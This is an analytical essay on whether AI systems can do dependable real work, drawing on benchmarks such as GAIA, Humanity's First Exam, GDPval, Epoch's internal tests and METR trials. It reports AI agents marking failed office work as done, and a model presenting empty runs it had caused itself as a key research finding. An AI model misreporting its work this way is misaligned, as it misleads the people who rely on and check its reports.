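Small error rates add up over a chain of tasks, just as they do over the steps of a single GAIA question. A system that gets each of ten linked tasks right 92% of the time, and never catches a mistake, gets through all ten less than half the time:

0.92¹⁰ ≈ 43%

| Success per task | Chain of 10 tasks | Chain of 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 43% | 0.02% |
| 98% | 82% | 13% |
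| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To finish ten tasks in a row 92% of the time, the system would need to get each one right 99.2% of the time. Its error rate per task would have to fall from 8% to 0.8%.

Mialon and colleagues use the term "partial automation" for work that a person still has to supervise. They argue that GAIA requires full automation because it accepts only exact answers. By that standard, a system that scores 92% on GAIA has achieved partial automation.

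But GAIA's human annotators also averaged 92%, so the same calculation gives them a 43% chance of finishing the chain of ten tasks. People get through long jobs because they notice when something looks wrong and go back. If a worker notices half of their mistakes and redoes those tasks once, their success rate rises from 92% to about 96% per task, and from 43% to 64% over ten tasks. Dependable work requires noticing mistakes as well as avoiding them, and a GAIA score doesn't measure the two separately.

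There is some evidence that AI agents are bad at noticing their own failures. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* cites an analysis of office workflows in which Claude Opus reported the work as done in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. A person would have to check all the work reported as done to find those failures. Zapier, which sells automation software, gives no comparable figure for people, who also hand in work without noticing its mistakes.

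### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released a test of reliability on easy questions in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 questions, which most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. Another shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

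The questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. A model gets credit for a family only if it gives 16 correct answers, four to each question, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The models could not search the web or run code.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but on average they got credit for only 85.8% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% of families. Claude Fable 5.2 got credit for 73.7% of families and the weakest model for 18.6%. The top five all solved every family when one success in four attempts was enough, so they had the necessary abilities but did not use them consistently.

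The results also show how the errors are distributed. If Astra's mistakes had been scattered at random, it would have answered all 16 questions correctly in

0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70%

of the families. Its actual score was 92.4%, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. METR found a similar pattern in GPT-5, which always succeeded on some tasks of a given length and always failed on others.

This pattern helps an employer who needs one small task done thousands of times, such as copying totals from similar forms, because a short trial will usually show whether the model can do it. The pattern helps much less for a job with many different tasks, because the model might usually fail any one of them. The chance of success on such a job falls as the job gets longer, roughly as in the table above.

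Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), 316 of the 544 questions include an image. Based on these figures, the models were at least about twice as likely to get an image question wrong as a text question. Letting them reason for longer also helped much less with images than with text.

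### Whether people would pass the same exam

Kelly and colleagues did not hold people to the 16-answer standard. According to Faisal, four people rated each original question, and it stayed in the exam only if at least three answered it correctly. People averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, seven points below Astra.

That comparison is rough, since the raters' average covers only the original questions and Astra's score also covers the variants. But Kelly and colleagues selected the questions in a way that favored people. They dropped questions that two or more raters got wrong, and kept an original question only if at least one of five AI models had failed it at least once in four attempts. A fair sample of easy questions would probably have given the models higher scores and people lower ones.

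The raters' average also shows how often people slip on easy questions. If it covers only the questions that stayed in the exam, each had either three or four correct raters out of four. All four were then right on this share of them:

(90.8 − 75) / (100 − 75) ≈ 63%

On more than a third of the questions, one person in four answered incorrectly. Someone who made random mistakes at the resulting rate across all the questions would give 16 correct answers in a row only 21% of the time. The true figure for people is probably much higher, because their mistakes would cluster too, but measuring it would require the same people to answer whole families of questions repeatedly.

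The exam therefore shows that the best models are inconsistent on easy questions, but it doesn't show that people are more consistent. People may still have an advantage when an answer matters. Someone who miscounts the mugs at a glance can count them again slowly, while extra reasoning did comparatively little to reduce the models' mistakes about images.

### Reliability on GAIA

Researchers at Princeton have measured reliability on GAIA itself. Princeton University's *Benchmark*, a page of results for 15 AI agents, gives each agent a reliability score between 0 and 1 alongside its accuracy. The score averages three things:

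- consistency, or whether repeated runs go the same way
- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success
- robustness, or whether it copes with faults, changes of format and reworded questions

In mid-2026, agents' accuracy ranged from 13% to 79%, but their reliability only from 0.69 to 0.85. An agent that answered just 26% of the questions correctly scored 0.82 for reliability, nearly the same as the most accurate agent's 0.84. This can happen because an agent that fails the same questions every time is still consistent. For getting the same outcome in repeated runs, the least and most accurate agents both scored 0.84. A high reliability score is therefore useful only if accuracy is also high.

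The scores for confidence matter more to an employer. One is the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen right answer than about a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The most accurate agent scored 0.57. It got about a fifth of the questions wrong, and its confidence was almost no help in finding them. Another agent was right only 68.5% of the time but scored 0.80. Someone who could check a third of the answers might prefer the second agent, because they could concentrate on the answers it was unsure about.

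Rewording a question often lowered accuracy. In Princeton University's *Robustness on GAIA*, rewording hurt eight of the 12 agents more than either of the other two kinds of change did. The three agents with accuracy above 60% all scored at least 0.87 for robustness to rewording, while the seven below 40% averaged 0.75. Better agents thus seem less sensitive to wording, though there are exceptions. On the page with 15 agents, the agent with the best overall reliability scored only 0.77.

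### Epoch AI's test on its own work

GAIA's questions are small jobs, but few people answer such questions for a living. Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. The idea began with its *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his own tasks to AI agents, which failed all of them.

In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

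In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch graded AI models' work with the same checklists it would use for an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment.

One of Astra's mistakes shows why 65% can still be a failure. While running a small experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A colleague who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion, even if the code, charts and text were good. In another task, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart, whereas an Epoch designer had drawn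 a simple one.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating 65% as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. They also report that an employer would have rejected or revised the work on each of those tasks if a person had submitted it.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four others on real Epoch tasks, and none met the employee standard. Yet Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks, and Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

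The test covers only eleven tasks from one research organization, a tiny sample of human work. New employees get comments on their first drafts, many of which wouldn't meet the full standard, so a fairer comparison would give a few new employees the same tasks, with one attempt and no help.

Epoch also removed a task from the test because AI had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. It makes sense for Epoch to concentrate on what AI can't yet do, but if it keeps removing the tasks that AI masters, the scores could stay below 100% even while AI takes over more of the work.

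### Freelance projects and office tasks

Two broader tests of paid work gave very different results in autumn 2025. One of them, the Remote Labor Index, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, in 23 fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People judged whether a reasonable client would have accepted the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects (six), and GPT-5 on 1.7%.

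GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, draws its tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI later reported 71% for GPT-5.2 and 83% for GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026.

Some of the difference between 2.5% and nearly half comes from the tasks. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index took people almost 29 hours on average, and many required working video, 3D models or other unusual files. A reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article notes that 45.6% of the failures were below professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. GDPval's tasks are shorter and come with much of the material the AI needs. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks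 tell us* gives the example of preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment, where the AI gets the buyer's request and a spreadsheet of prices and only has to find the relevant international standards online. Epoch AI's article also describes another test, in which the AI has to pick out the right documents from files about unrelated clients and projects, as an employee often would.

The two tests also use different standards. An AI that beats a professional in 83% of comparisons may still produce unusable work in some of the other 17%, and GDPval counts a narrow loss the same as a disastrous one. The Remote Labor Index measures whether a client would accept the work, which is closer to what an employer needs to know. But its 2.5% figure is more than a year old and predates every model in Epoch's October and November tests, so it doesn't show how much freelance work AI can do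 today.

Newer tests show both rapid progress and remaining failures. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the leading models scored below 25% on a University of California, Berkeley test of job tasks from more than 50 industries. That test appears to be Agents' Last Exam, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% in September. If both scores were measured the same way, the best result more than doubled in about two months.

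*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticizes GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. Its benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where Kan and colleagues expect the strongest models to be most valuable, including chip design, biology and law, but not government or real estate. That choice is sensible for tracking what companies will pay frontier models to do, but a sample based on the whole economy is better for judging whether AI can do most human work. GDPx also shows how uneven a leading model can be. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering.

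### Whether AI makes programmers faster

METR has tested the effect of AI on real work more directly by measuring how long programmers take with and without it. In its first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

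Models of the time already did well on programming benchmarks, so high scores didn't guarantee faster work. Benchmark tasks usually describe everything a model needs, while the developers had much unwritten knowledge of their projects that the AI lacked. The developers also spent time checking and correcting the AI's code.

METR began its follow-up in August 2025 and reported the first results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the uncertainty range was from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

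METR thought these figures were too low because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and some had declined to take part. The trial therefore probably missed the work on which AI helped most. On its own, the developers' reluctance to work without AI is weaker evidence that it helped them, since developers in the first trial liked using AI while it was slowing them down.

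Both trials measured whether AI helps a person, which is a less demanding test than whether it can do the job alone. They also predate the models of late 2026. They are good evidence that a model can score well on benchmarks without being as useful in practice, but weak evidence of how large that gap is now.

### Proofs and rewritten programs

The same generation of models that failed Epoch's tasks has done things that almost no person could. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. An OpenAI system also produced a proof about the Yang–Mills equations, which describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that the written version runs to 1,147 pages and that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed a version in Lean, a language in which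 a computer checks every step. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising.

An unreliable system can do reliable work if a good automatic check catches its mistakes, which is why these results don't contradict the arithmetic of long chains. A system that got each of a proof's 1,000 steps right 99% of the time would complete the proof without a mistake about once in 23,000 tries. But if a program rejects every wrong step immediately, the system can retry just that step, and it needs only about 1,010 attempts at individual steps on average. Engineers can similarly check a rewritten program by running the old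 and new versions and comparing what they do.

Nothing comparable could have shown Astra that its own settings caused the 22% of its runs that were empty. Todd and his critics disagree about how fast AI will improve at work that is hard to check. But even if AI becomes good at such work, someone will need to catch the remaining mistakes that programs can't.

An automatic check is not always enough, either. It can show that an idea has failed, but the model still has to come up with a better one. Epoch AI tested whether models could discover a new technique for training AI, an area in which a computer can measure the result (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The models had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement from a technique that people had recently found and the models had never seen.

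### Two readings of the remaining shortfall

Dependable work may simply be the next gap to close, as the gaps on GAIA and MMLU did. Ho's agents failed every task he gave them, but by October, Epoch could partly delegate its basic charts to AI. Scores on GDPval rose from under half to 83% in about six months. On OSWorld 2.0, a newer test of computer use, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75. According to Mantell and Stewart, models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty within six months. Each game requires a long chain of decisions, so this is some evidence that models are getting better at such chains. At the hardest difficulty, though, the best model won 20% of its games, while top players win an estimated 85%.

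On the other reading, the old gaps measured how well models answered separate questions with short answers, like those in GAIA and GPQA. A job also requires deciding what matters, keeping track of a project and noticing when a result makes no sense. Models reached human scores on the questions without being able to do the jobs. Similarly, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI and says that its weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors. His definition of AGI covers intellectual tasks on a computer and leaves out most actual jobs.

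The two readings are partly compatible, since the old gaps may have measured something other than dependable work and the new gap may still close within a year or two. They conflict on whether models that improve on benchmarks also become more dependable at work. If benchmark scores and dependable work depend mostly on the same general ability, a model that scores much higher on the ECI should also do much better at Epoch's tasks. If they depend on different abilities, benchmark scores could keep rising while scores on those tasks stay flat.

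The evidence so far is mixed. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were among the strongest models on benchmarks and also led Epoch's October test, while models with publicly available weights struggled even on its well-defined tasks. That suggests that benchmarks and Epoch's test draw on a shared ability. But Fable 5.2, one of the two models at the top of the ECI, trailed Gemini 4 Carbon by 7 points on the share of families it answered consistently in Humanity's First Exam. Epoch's two rounds can't settle the matter, because they were only weeks apart and a finding that no model met the standard doesn't show how close each one came.

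A better test would use a fixed set of private work tasks from many employers and keep tasks even after AI mastered them. New employees would do the same tasks under the same rules, and graders would not know whether a person or an AI had done the work. Researchers would repeat the test with each new generation of models for two or three years. If the work scores rose in step with the ECI and reached the new employees' level, the gap in dependable work would have closed as the older benchmark gaps did. If the ECI rose by another 20 points, as it did between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but the work scores hardly moved, the older benchmark gaps would have measured something other than dependable work.
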